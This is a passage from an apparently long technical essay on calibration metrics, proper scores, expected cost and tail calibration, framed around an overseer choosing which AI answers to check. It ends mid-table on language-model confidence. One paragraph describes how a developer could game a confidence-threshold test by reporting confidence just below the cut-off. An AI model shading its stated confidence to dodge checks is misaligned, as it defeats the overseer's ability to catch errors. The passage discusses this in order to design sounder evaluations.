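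The weights also depend on how one measures cost. If a check costs every user the same and costs are measured in checks, the Brier weight becomes 2c and the log weight becomes 1/(1 − c). The log score then gives users with low thresholds almost equal weight, while the Brier score gives them almost none. Ferrer and Ramos scale costs in a third way, which gives the log score equal weight at all thresholds and the Brier score the most weight at middle thresholds. The scores themselves are the same under all three scalings.

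Schneider and colleagues call the weights of all three scores "pathological" because accuracy assumes equal costs, the Brier score reflects no judgement about costs, and the log score puts unlimited weight on extreme thresholds, where one kind of error costs almost nothing. Their objection to accuracy is convincing however costs are measured, but the one to the log score is weaker for an overseer whose errors are costly, because the score's unlimited weight near 0 disappears when costs are counted in checks.

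### Systems A and B under different weights

The costs of A and B at four thresholds show why the weights matter:

| Loss from a missed error, in checks | Threshold c | Cost, System A | Cost, System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.073 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.128 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.085 | 0.121 |

B has lower error costs than A at every threshold below 0.2 and higher error costs at every threshold above it. Whether a score ranks A or B higher therefore depends on how much weight it puts on each side of 0.2.

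A has a better Brier score than B (0.138 against 0.178) and a better log score (0.448 against 0.522). But 79% of A's Brier score and 87% of B's come from thresholds above 0.2, which apply only to users for whom a missed error costs less than five checks. Most of each Brier score is therefore irrelevant to users whose errors cost more.

Replacing any stated chance of error above 0.2 with 0.2 removes those thresholds. A right answer then adds e² to the score, and a wrong one adds (1 − e)² − 0.64. B now does better, with an average of 0.023 against 0.029 for A (lower is better). B also does better on the log score restricted in the same way, with 0.133 against 0.175.

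These costs exclude the checks on wrong answers that would be needed even with perfect foresight, and B needs more of those checks. Including them in the restricted Brier score narrows B's lead, but B still does better, with 0.033 to A's 0.036.

Ferrer and Ramos recommend dividing a system's score by the score of the best system that ignores its input. For these scores, that system always states the base rate. Dividing the full log score this way gives 0.98 for A and 0.94 for B, which reverses their ranking because the two systems have different base rates. This ratio has the same limits as the Brier skill score for comparing AI systems.

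Ferrer and Ramos also argue that calibration metrics should play no part in choosing between systems. Researchers often report a calibration error together with accuracy, but if each system is better on one of these metrics, the two numbers don't settle which system is better overall. Even when one system is better on both, it can be the worse choice for some users, as A is for an overseer with a 2% threshold, who would incur higher costs with A than with B. Ferrer and Ramos would use proper scores instead, and say that a system with a better score has better probabilities. But those probabilities are better for the mixture of users that the score assumes, and the ordinary Brier score and its restricted version rank A and B differently because they assume different mixtures.

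### Why ECE has no such weights

Schneider and colleagues prove that ECE can't consistently rank systems by expected cost. Their proof relies on a property they call decision-alignment. A metric is decision-aligned with a family of decisions if, under some weighting of those decisions, it always ranks predictions in the same order as their average utility, including ties. Any weighting is allowed, but the same one has to work for every possible set of predictions.

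The overseer makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each answer, and each decision has its own cost. Changing one answer's confidence can therefore affect only that answer's cost, so whether the change helps can't depend on the other answers' confidences. The same is true of a weighted average of costs over many overseers, so any metric that ranks predictions in the same order as that average must also have this property.

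Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't correspond to any set of error costs, because the effect of changing one answer's confidence depends on the other answers in its bin. Suppose a bin running from 75% to 90% confidence holds ten answers, eight of them right, and the confidence of one right answer is raised from 78% to 88%. If the other nine are stated at 78%, the bin's average confidence rises from 78% to 79%, closer to its accuracy of 80%, and ECE improves. If the other nine are stated at 82%, the average rises from 81.6% to 82.6%, further from 80%, and ECE gets worse. For any overseer who checks answers below a confidence threshold, the change either saves a needless check or makes no difference, whatever the confidence of the other nine.

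Ranking measures fail for a similar reason. Raising a right answer's confidence from 80% to 85% improves the area under the ROC curve only if a wrong answer has a confidence in that range, such as 83%. The proof by Schneider and colleagues also covers two other ranking measures.

The proof rules out a guarantee that ECE agrees with users' costs. ECE may still often agree with them in practice, which only experiments can settle. The proof also applies only when each decision is independent of the others. If the task is to pick the best k items from a list, whether one item is picked depends on all the others. None of the standard metrics that Schneider and colleagues examined, including the Brier and log scores, is aligned with that task either. Their counterexample is a list with no good items, where every selection is equally worthless but the metrics still give different scores to different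 predictions.

### Metrics with weights chosen in advance

Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weights openly. For their prior-weighted utility metrics, the evaluator takes a family of decisions, such as yes-or-no choices with different thresholds, and chooses a prior, or distribution of weights, over those thresholds. The evaluator then uses these weights to average the cost of the decisions that the predictions would lead to. For yes-or-no decisions, this is Schervish's formula with w(c) chosen by the evaluator, so it is always a proper score.

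For their own tests, they chose a Beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 10. It peaks at a threshold of 0.10, where a missed event is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Its median is 0.148, and 90% of its weight lies between 0.033 and 0.364, where misses are between 29 and 1.7 times as bad as false alarms. They suggest setting the peak from one fact an expert can supply, such as the typical ratio between the two costs, and making the distribution narrower the more certain the expert is.

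This metric gives 0.092 for A and 0.098 for B. A still scores better because about a third of the weight lies above 0.2 and only about 2% lies below the threshold of an overseer who loses 50 on a missed error. Moving the peak to 0.02, with a = 2 and b = 50, gives 0.033 for A and 0.023 for B, so B now scores better. A metric whose prior reflects unequal costs can therefore still rank the wrong system first for an overseer whose costs are more unequal than the prior assumes.

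#### Results on benchmarks

To test the metrics, Schneider and colleagues trained ten kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to ensembles of neural networks, on five public datasets. They ranked the classifiers by each metric and by the utility of the decisions they led to, and repeated this with 100 different splits of the data. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs agree. These are the median values for yes-or-no decisions:

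| Dataset | ECE | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The new metric did best on every dataset, but it had an advantage because the researchers drew the thresholds used to calculate utility from the same distribution that supplied the metric's weights. Even so, its lead over the log score was only 0.07 to 0.15, which means it put roughly two or three more pairs out of 45 in the right order. ECE was usually much further behind. Someone who now selects models by ECE would probably get most of the benefit by switching to any strictly proper score.

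Results for picking the top few items were less consistent. The median tau between utility and the metric designed for that task was 1.00 (perfect agreement) on the mushroom data but −0.11 on the ionosphere data.

#### A wind farm and two lenders

Three case studies used payoffs that the researchers had not designed around their metrics. In the first, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and may have to pay if it produces more or less than it promised. When a forecast is too uncertain, it can be better not to bid. The researchers trained models on Belgian data from June to November 2024 and used the models' forecasts to bid for each hour of December. They resampled the days of December 100 times to see how much the results depended on particular days.

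| Metric | Median tau with profit | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Log score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| First prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Because the forecasts are of a quantity, ECE here measures how often the outcome falls outside the forecast's stated ranges. The intervals for all the metrics tested include zero, so they don't support Schneider and colleagues' description of the new metrics as the only ones with a stable positive relationship to profit. A tau of 0.16 means that only 58% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. One month at one wind farm is too little evidence to choose between these metrics.

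The other two cases involved lending. In one, a bank approves or rejects credit requests and loses 75% of the credit line when a borrower defaults. The prior-weighted metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the bank's payoff, even though the thresholds in one of the two datasets were far from those assumed in the prior. In the other case, an investor with a fixed budget chooses among risky loans, and the metric for picking top items came second.

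### Varying the base rate instead of the costs

A hospital may know how bad each type of error is but not how common the disease will be among its patients. Flores and colleagues designed a version of the log score for this situation. It fixes the ratio of the two error costs and averages over a range of base rates.

This is closely related to averaging over thresholds. Ferrer shows that, when correct decisions cost nothing, the costs and the base rate affect the comparison only through the product of the cost ratio and the odds of the event. A change in the base rate therefore has the same effect as a change in the costs. Suppose an AI system moves to harder questions and the odds of an error triple, while its right and wrong answers otherwise look the same. An answer that had a 1% chance of error would now have about a 3% chance, so an overseer who checks answers with more than a 2% chance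 of error should start checking it.

The ordinary log score can be seen as average accuracy over all possible base rates, weighted evenly on the log-odds scale. Flores and colleagues consider that range far too wide for medicine, so they ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible base rates. They keep the log-odds scale because a disease can be many times more common in one population than in another. If the experts' range is one case in 10,000 to one in 100, for instance, about half the weight falls on each side of one in 1,000.

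The score is calculated by reweighting the test data, adjusting the probabilities for the cost ratio, and then taking a log score in which any probability outside the range is moved to the nearest end. As a result, differences between probabilities don't affect the score if those probabilities would lead to the same decision at every plausible base rate.

Flores and colleagues illustrate the approach with predictions of death in hospital from a public dataset on intensive care. The predictions had a noticeably better ROC area for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, meaning they separated survivors from non-survivors better. But at equal death rates, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients because the predictions for them were badly miscalibrated. Miscalibration caused almost no loss among Caucasian patients. The score measures losses from poor separation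 and from miscalibration in the same units, so the researchers could see which was larger. The public data contain too few African American patients to show that these differences hold more widely.

The method assumes that patients with a given disease look the same wherever they are treated and that only their number changes. This is plausible for many diagnoses but less certain for an AI system answering new questions, where its wrong answers may come with different confidences than before. Flores and colleagues also leave uncertainty about the costs to future work, because averaging over both costs and base rates produces formulas that are hard to interpret and slow to compute.

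### Reporting the cost itself

Ferrer argues that when the application is known, researchers should skip general scores and report the expected cost. With help from experts, they should set a cost for each combination of true class and decision, then average the costs over the test cases. The decisions don't have to match the classes. For example, a brain scan either shows a tumor or doesn't, but the doctor may operate, send the patient home or order more tests. Researchers in speaker recognition have used expected cost as a standard measure for years, including in evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST.

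Ferrer divides the result by the cost of the best fixed decision, so a value above 1 means the system's decisions are worse than always making that one. For the overseer who loses 50 on a missed error, System A scores 1.3 and System B scores 0.9.

Expected cost also lets us replace the base rate in the test data with the one expected in use. If both systems were wrong 30% of the time but accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, A's cost would rise to 1.70 per answer and B's to 0.94. B's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the error rates in the original test.

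The F-score, a popular alternative that combines precision and recall, can't be relied on in the same way. Ferrer shows that if two systems have the same expected cost, the one that flags more cases gets the higher F-score, whether or not the flags are correct. An overseer using the F-score would therefore reward extra checks that don't lower the expected cost.

Expected cost measures performance under only one set of costs. Two systems that lead to the same decisions at a 2% threshold get the same expected cost, even if one would be much worse at 5%. Ferrer therefore recommends expected cost only when the application is well defined and won't change, and a strictly proper score otherwise.

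### How much does a wrong choice of weights matter?

A score isn't neutral just because the evaluator didn't choose its weights. Accuracy puts all the weight on users with a threshold of 0.5, and the Brier score gives thresholds above 0.5 as much weight as those below it. When developers do choose the weights, they could pick ones that favor their own system, a reasonable worry that Schneider and colleagues share. They advise evaluators to state the prior, to base it on the intended use instead of tuning it on test results, and to repeat the comparison with a shifted peak.

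Schneider and colleagues also tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They kept their metric's peak at 0.10 but moved the peak of the users' actual thresholds to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90. The move to 0.20 had no noticeable effect on how well the metric agreed with utility. The moves to 0.50 and 0.90 reduced the agreement slightly, but the metric remained among the best. Accuracy did much better when the users' thresholds were centered on 0.50, as expected from its weights.

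That seems to conflict with the example of A and B, where moving the peak from 0.10 to 0.02 changed which system scored better. The likely explanation is that some models in the benchmarks were better than others at almost every threshold. If one system costs less than another at every threshold, every proper score will rate it at least as highly, whatever the weights. The weights can change the ranking only when the systems' costs cross, as those of A and B do at 0.2.

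An evaluator can look for a crossing by plotting each system's cost against the threshold, in what statisticians call a Murphy diagram. For A and B, the plot would show that if all thresholds up to some maximum get equal weight and higher ones get none, B scores better as long as that maximum is below about 0.25. So the evaluator doesn't need exact weights to compare them, only to know whether nearly all users lose at least four or five times as much from a missed error as from a check.

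## How can overconfidence be measured where errors are rare?

An overseer with a low threshold mainly needs to know how often the highest-confidence answers are wrong. Systems A and B each had 2,000 such answers, enough to make the difference between them obvious. Real tests often contain far fewer, and most systems get nearly all of them right.

### How much does an error-free test prove?

Suppose a system is wrong with probability p on each answer, independently of the others. The chance that n answers contain no errors is

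(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If a test of n answers finds no errors, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on the error rate, because with any higher rate an error-free test would have had less than a 5% chance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they read about an operation with no reported complications.

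By this rule, supporting a confidence of 99.9% takes about 3,000 answers without an error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. A model that produces one harmful output per 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. The largest test it reviewed had 2,100 prompts, so even finding no harmful outputs could only show that the rate is probably below one in 700.

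For a system like A, the problem starts at much lower confidences. A test of 200 questions would put about 40 of its answers in the 99% group. These answers are wrong 5% of the time, but there is a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that all 40 are right, so a developer who ran this test could easily miss the fault. Finding exactly one error wouldn't help tell A from B, because both systems have a 27% chance of making exactly one.

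A good system can also often fail a test that allows no errors. Under the rule of three, an evaluator needs 150 answers with no errors to show that the error rate is below the overseer's 2% threshold. System B's error rate is only 1%, but it would make at least one error in 78% of such tests. The evaluator needs a test large enough to allow for a few errors.

The answers also have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures and found that OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. Three thousand attempts at one task can show that the system handles that task reliably, but they provide little evidence about its error rate on other tasks.

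### What should a report say about the highest confidences?

A report should give the number of answers in the high-confidence group, the number of errors, the gap between accuracy and confidence with its sign, and an interval for the error rate. A negative gap means overconfidence. For answers at 99%, the results could look like this:

| Test | Answers | Wrong | Gap | 95% interval for the error rate |
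|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 10,000 questions | 2,000 | 100 | −4 points | 4.1% to 6.0% |
| System B, 10,000 questions | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| System A, 200 questions, typical result | 40 | 2 | −4 points | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| System A, 200 questions, lucky result | 40 | 0 | +1 point | 0% to 8.8% |

The overseer can compare each interval with her 2% threshold. In the large tests, A's whole interval is above 2% and B's is below it, so she should check A's answers and accept B's. Both intervals from the small test include 2%, so she needs more data. Without the interval, the lucky result would make A look slightly underconfident.

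The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which works better here than the textbook formula (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors). With no errors in 40 answers, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never makes errors. With two errors, it runs from about −2% to 12%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) warns that the textbook interval is erratic for proportions near 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that with 100 questions, textbook intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. In tests reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals and Jeffreys intervals, which are Bayesian, did best on yes-or-no data.

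The raw counts matter too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* points out that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't give the denominator or explain how it rounded.

Most real systems state many different confidences. The evaluator can then take every answer above the overseer's cut-off, add up the stated chances of error, and compare the total with the number of errors. System A's 2,000 answers at 99% should contain 20 errors but contain 100, five times as many. (The Calibrated Size Ratio averages this same ratio over all of a system's answers.)

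Checking answers is often the part of a test that takes the most work. An evaluator who can check only 2,000 answers could ask 10,000 questions and check the 2,000 answers with the highest confidence. Starting with known errors gives misleading results, though it may seem even more efficient because errors are so rare.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, although the supreme court later acquitted them. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if forecasts count only when disaster strikes, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

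Their simulation shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Each of 10,000 outcomes is the sum of random noise and a signal that forecasters can see. The ideal forecaster predicts the signal. A second forecaster always predicts the long-run average, and a third always adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
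| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Biased upwards | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The biased forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. These outcomes usually combine a high signal with a lot of upward noise, which the ideal forecast can't include. When the outcome is 2, for example, the ideal forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the biased forecast averages 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. The effect disappears if the signal explains nearly all of the outcome, so it mainly affects events that are hard to predict.

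Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. One model had the best scores over all quarters, but a simpler model beat it on the roughly one-tenth of quarters with unusually low growth or high inflation. When judged only on the high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

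#### Judging AI systems by their failures

A collection of known AI failures creates the same problem. Every answer in it is wrong, so any confidence above 0% looks like overconfidence. System B's 20 wrong answers at 99% would look terrible there, although a perfectly calibrated system makes 20 errors in every 2,000 answers at that confidence. B's developer could most easily improve its results on the collection by lowering every confidence to 50%, but then the overseer would have to check every answer.

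Evaluators should select cases by what the system forecast and include both right and wrong answers. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012) explain in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* that the choice of cases must not depend on the outcome, because forecasters don't know it when they issue a forecast. Collections of failures are still useful for deciding where to look. If many failures involve drug doses, evaluators can collect new high-confidence answers about drug doses and count how many are wrong.

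A forecaster who can influence which cases count may still be able to cheat. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two systems for forecasting heavy rain. If the agency uses only the hours when system A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Similarly, if an AI system is tested only on answers given with at least 99% confidence, its developer could make it report 98.9% for the doubtful ones. An overseer who accepts everything above 98% without checking would still accept them. If the test instead covers every answer above her cut-off, the developer can keep an answer out of the test only by lowering its confidence to a level at which she would check it.

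### Can a score emphasize extreme outcomes?

Instead of discarding the ordinary cases, a score can give more weight to extreme outcomes. For a quantity such as rainfall, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Every amount z defines a yes-or-no event, namely that the outcome y is at most z, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all these events:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

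Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each squared difference by a weight w(z), such as 1 above some high threshold and 0 below it. These weights apply to outcome sizes, unlike the weights behind the Brier and log scores, which apply to cost ratios.

The weighted score remains proper because it uses every case, so a false alarm still counts against the forecaster. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, it restored the correct ranking when the weight covered only the range of the largest 5% of outcomes. The ideal forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run forecast 0.019 and the biased forecaster 0.575 (lower is better). Taggart shows how to do the same for single-number forecasts by splitting the squared error into a part for ordinary values and a part for extreme ones.

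However, weighting can't make up for missing data. In another experiment, Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extremes were fairly common. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores increasingly favored a forecast that understated the probability of extremes. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gives extremes the lowest probability always scores best. Similarly, if a test finds no errors among 40 AI answers, a system that stated 99.99% confidence in each gets a better Brier or log score than one that stated 99%, whether or not the extra confidence is justified.

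#### Why scores can't identify the right tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that this difficulty doesn't go away even when we know the expected score exactly. Let G be the true distribution of outcomes and F a distribution with a much heavier tail, meaning that very large outcomes are much more likely. Now consider a forecast that mixes a small share λ of F into G. For any proper score, the mixture's expected score is worse than that of the true distribution by at most

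λ/(1 − λ) × (a fixed number that depends on F and G).

This penalty approaches zero as λ does. But far enough into the tail, even a tiny share of F dominates the mixture, so the mixture's tail is completely wrong.

Suppose the true probability that a loss exceeds x is e^(−x), while the distribution F puts it at 1/(1 + x)². A forecast that mixes one part in a million of F into the true distribution scores almost perfectly, yet it makes a loss above 30 about 11,000 times too likely. A strictly proper score still gives the true distribution the best expected score, but the difference can be too small for any realistic test to detect. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI models that forecast whole distributions.

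Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, propose a way around the proof for heavy-tailed quantities such as insurance claims. They divide only the largest observations by a high threshold and score the results against the tail shape that each model predicts. The threshold rises as the data grow, so the score concentrates on increasingly extreme outcomes. Although this method selects cases by outcome, it doesn't reward predicting disaster every time, because it scores only how well a model predicts the sizes of outcomes above the threshold. For the same reason, it can't show whether a model predicts the right number of them.

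### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) checks directly whether forecasts of extremes are calibrated, instead of relying on a single score. The usual calibration check is whether a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution, and a forecaster can pass it and still be wrong about extremes.

In one of their examples, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On half the occasions, chosen at random, the forecaster puts half the probability between −1 and 0. On the rest, the forecaster puts half between 1 and 2. No outcome ever falls in either range. The outcomes always fall in the upper half of the first kind of forecast and the lower half of the second, so together the forecasts pass the usual check perfectly. But they give outcomes above 0.9 an average probability of 30%, when the true figure is 10%.

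This can't happen under a stricter definition of calibration, which requires that outcomes follow the forecast distribution across all the times the forecaster issues it. Forecasts that meet this definition are also calibrated in the tail. For right-or-wrong answers, this means calibration at every confidence level, so a system that truly meets the definition can't be overconfident at 99%. The problem arises with checks that average over different confidence levels.

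#### How often and how much

Tail calibration has two conditions, which should hold more and more closely as the threshold t rises. The first is about how often outcomes exceed t, and Allen and colleagues measure it with the ratio

(number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t),

which should be close to 1. A higher ratio means that the forecasts understate the risk. This is the same calculation as comparing 100 errors with the 20 that System A's confidences implied.

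The second condition is about how far outcomes exceed t. For each outcome y above t, one calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast distribution above t. These positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, extreme outcomes are larger than forecast.

Forecasts can meet either condition without the other. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every flood above a certain level can still be right about how large those floods are relative to one another. Another forecaster might predict the right number of extreme storms overall but confuse calm days with stormy ones. Most extreme storms then come on days when this forecaster expects ordinary conditions and underestimates their size.

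#### Heavy rain in Europe

Allen and colleagues tested one-day rain forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from 2017 and 2018. They looked at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, which roughly correspond to the wettest 3%, 1% and 0.5% of cases.

| Forecast | Overall calibration | Calibration for heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's ensemble of 51 forecasts | Poor | Very poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
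| Ensemble smoothed into a continuous curve | Worse than the raw ensemble | Better than the raw ensemble, but still poor |
| Corrected, using a logistic curve | Much better | Poor, with heavy rain too unlikely |
| Corrected, using an extreme-value curve | Much better | Good |

The two corrected forecasts differ only in the family of curves used to describe the rain. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better than the extreme-value version's, so someone choosing by CRPS would have picked the forecast that understates the risk of heavy rain. The usual calibration check would not have revealed the mistake either.

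The extreme-value forecasts failed a statistical test of the rainfall amounts above 5 mm and 10 mm. They passed that test at 15 mm, but narrowly failed another test of their forecasts of how often rain would exceed 15 mm. Only about 400 cases were above that level. The tests also treated the cases as independent, which they probably weren't, since one storm can bring heavy rain to several stations.

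### Training for better tails

If the tail barely affects ordinary scores, models trained on them may forecast it poorly. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found this in three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They trained the same neural network 100 times on the CRPS, varying only the randomness in training. The 100 networks had almost the same score and overall calibration, but for winds above 12.5 metres per second, the strongest 2.5% or so, some were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated.

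The researchers then tried two changes to the training. One added a penalty for tail miscalibration, and the other added the threshold-weighted CRPS. They compared the results with ordinary training for three kinds of model:

| Model | Miscalibration with the tail penalty | Miscalibration with the weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Tail 65% lower, overall 187% higher | Tail 45% lower, overall 14% higher |
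| Neural networks (average of 100) | Tail 2% lower, overall 16% higher | Tail 49% lower, overall 10% lower |
| Generative models (average of 100) | Tail 57% lower, overall 42% higher | Tail 49% lower, overall 1% lower |

The linear model's overall miscalibration was small to begin with, so the 187% increase is less serious than it looks. In absolute terms, tail calibration improved by more than overall calibration worsened. But the penalty also worsened the linear model's CRPS by 4.8%, compared with 0.1% for the weighted score. The weighted score seems the better choice in this study because it roughly halved tail miscalibration in all three kinds of model and did little harm elsewhere. The researchers didn't have enough data to use higher thresholds, so it is unknown whether this holds for much rarer events.

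### From the size of an outcome to a wrong answer

Not all of these methods carry over to AI confidence, because they were designed for outcomes that vary in size. An answer is either right or wrong, so it has no size to compare with a threshold. These studies look at the tail of outcomes, but the high-confidence tail is made up of forecasts, and checking it means counting the errors among the answers with the highest confidence.

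The methods do apply directly when an AI system forecasts the size of a harm, such as the damage from a flood or the loss from a fraudulent payment. An overseer may need such forecasts even if she has calibrated confidences, because the loss from a missed error can vary widely. Suppose a check costs 1, and 95% of missed errors cost 10 while the other 5% cost 810. The average loss is 50, which gives the familiar threshold of 2%. But System B made only 20 errors in its 2,000 answers at 99% confidence, and there is a 36% chance that none of them was expensive. If none was, the overseer would estimate the average loss at 10 and raise her threshold to 10%. She would then accept System A's answers at 99% confidence even if she knew that 5% of them were wrong, although checking them would be cheaper.

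## How trustworthy are language models' confidences, above all the highest ones?

Some recent language models are almost never wrong on their highest-confidence answers, while others are wrong on 15% to 30% of them. The error rate depends on the model, the task, and how the overseer obtains the confidence, since different methods can give different numbers for the same answer.

### Four sources of confidence

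A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This is easiest to use in a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. The product shrinks as answers get longer. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of 36%. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 95% here. Both numbers describe how likely the model was to write those words, which can be very different from the chance that the answer is right.

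The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, including commercial ones that don't provide token probabilities, but the reply can be uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

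A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This takes more compute, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Different models can also share such mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of them wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as expected by chance. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, agreement among repeated answers averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. An overseer who checks one model with another could therefore miss some of the first model's most confident errors.

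The fourth method is to train a probe to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. This requires labelled answers and access to those activations, which outside users of commercial models don't have.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions, using small models such as Google's Gemma-3-4B. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the average token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The gap was largest when the model's probability was spread over several first tokens, a sign of real uncertainty, but its stated confidence was still high.

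One reason is that a stated percentage is generated text, which need not draw on whatever information the network holds about its chance of being right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy and stated confidence vary along almost perpendicular directions in the network's activations. The cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. When the researchers used the accuracy signal to adjust the stated confidence, calibration error fell substantially in every model they tested.

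### What counts as a right answer

Measuring calibration also requires deciding whether each answer is right, which is difficult for free text. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times and writes "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "The capital is Canberra" three times. Comparing the exact words gives only 40% agreement, although all ten answers mean the same thing. Token probabilities have the same problem because the model divides its probability among the wordings. Grouping answers by meaning, then adding up the shares or probabilities in each group, fixes this.

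Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call such grouping a starting point, since many open-ended questions have no single right answer. It also has to be clear whether a confidence covers one claim or the whole answer. If a long answer makes ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90%.

Even short answers need a reliable answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses another language model, o3-mini, to compare each answer with the key. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the organizers removed faulty questions after the public reported them, and CAIS has continued to clean up a separate version. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found six questions on which all four of its models were marked wrong, including one where the key is B and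 every model chose D. The models may have made the same mistake, or the key may be wrong.

Faulty answer keys distort measured error rates most at high confidence, where real errors are rare. Suppose System B's answers at 99% confidence are wrong 1% of the time, but the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions. The test would mark about 3% of those answers as wrong, and an overseer who checks answers when their error rate exceeds 2% would check them all unnecessarily.

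### Errors among the most confident answers

Developers seldom publish the calibration figures an overseer needs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine model reports, though those reports covered dozens of other benchmarks. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included calibration results, but the later OpenAI reports that the two researchers reviewed did not. Most of the evidence on current models therefore comes from outside tests.

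One of the clearest is *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which asked models to answer questions as agents and state a confidence from 0 to 100. For answers stated at 90 or more, it gives the number of answers, their accuracy and their average confidence. From these one can calculate how many errors the confidences imply, and a Wilson interval for the true error rate:

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
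|---|---|---|
| Answers stated at 90 or more | 97 | 123 |
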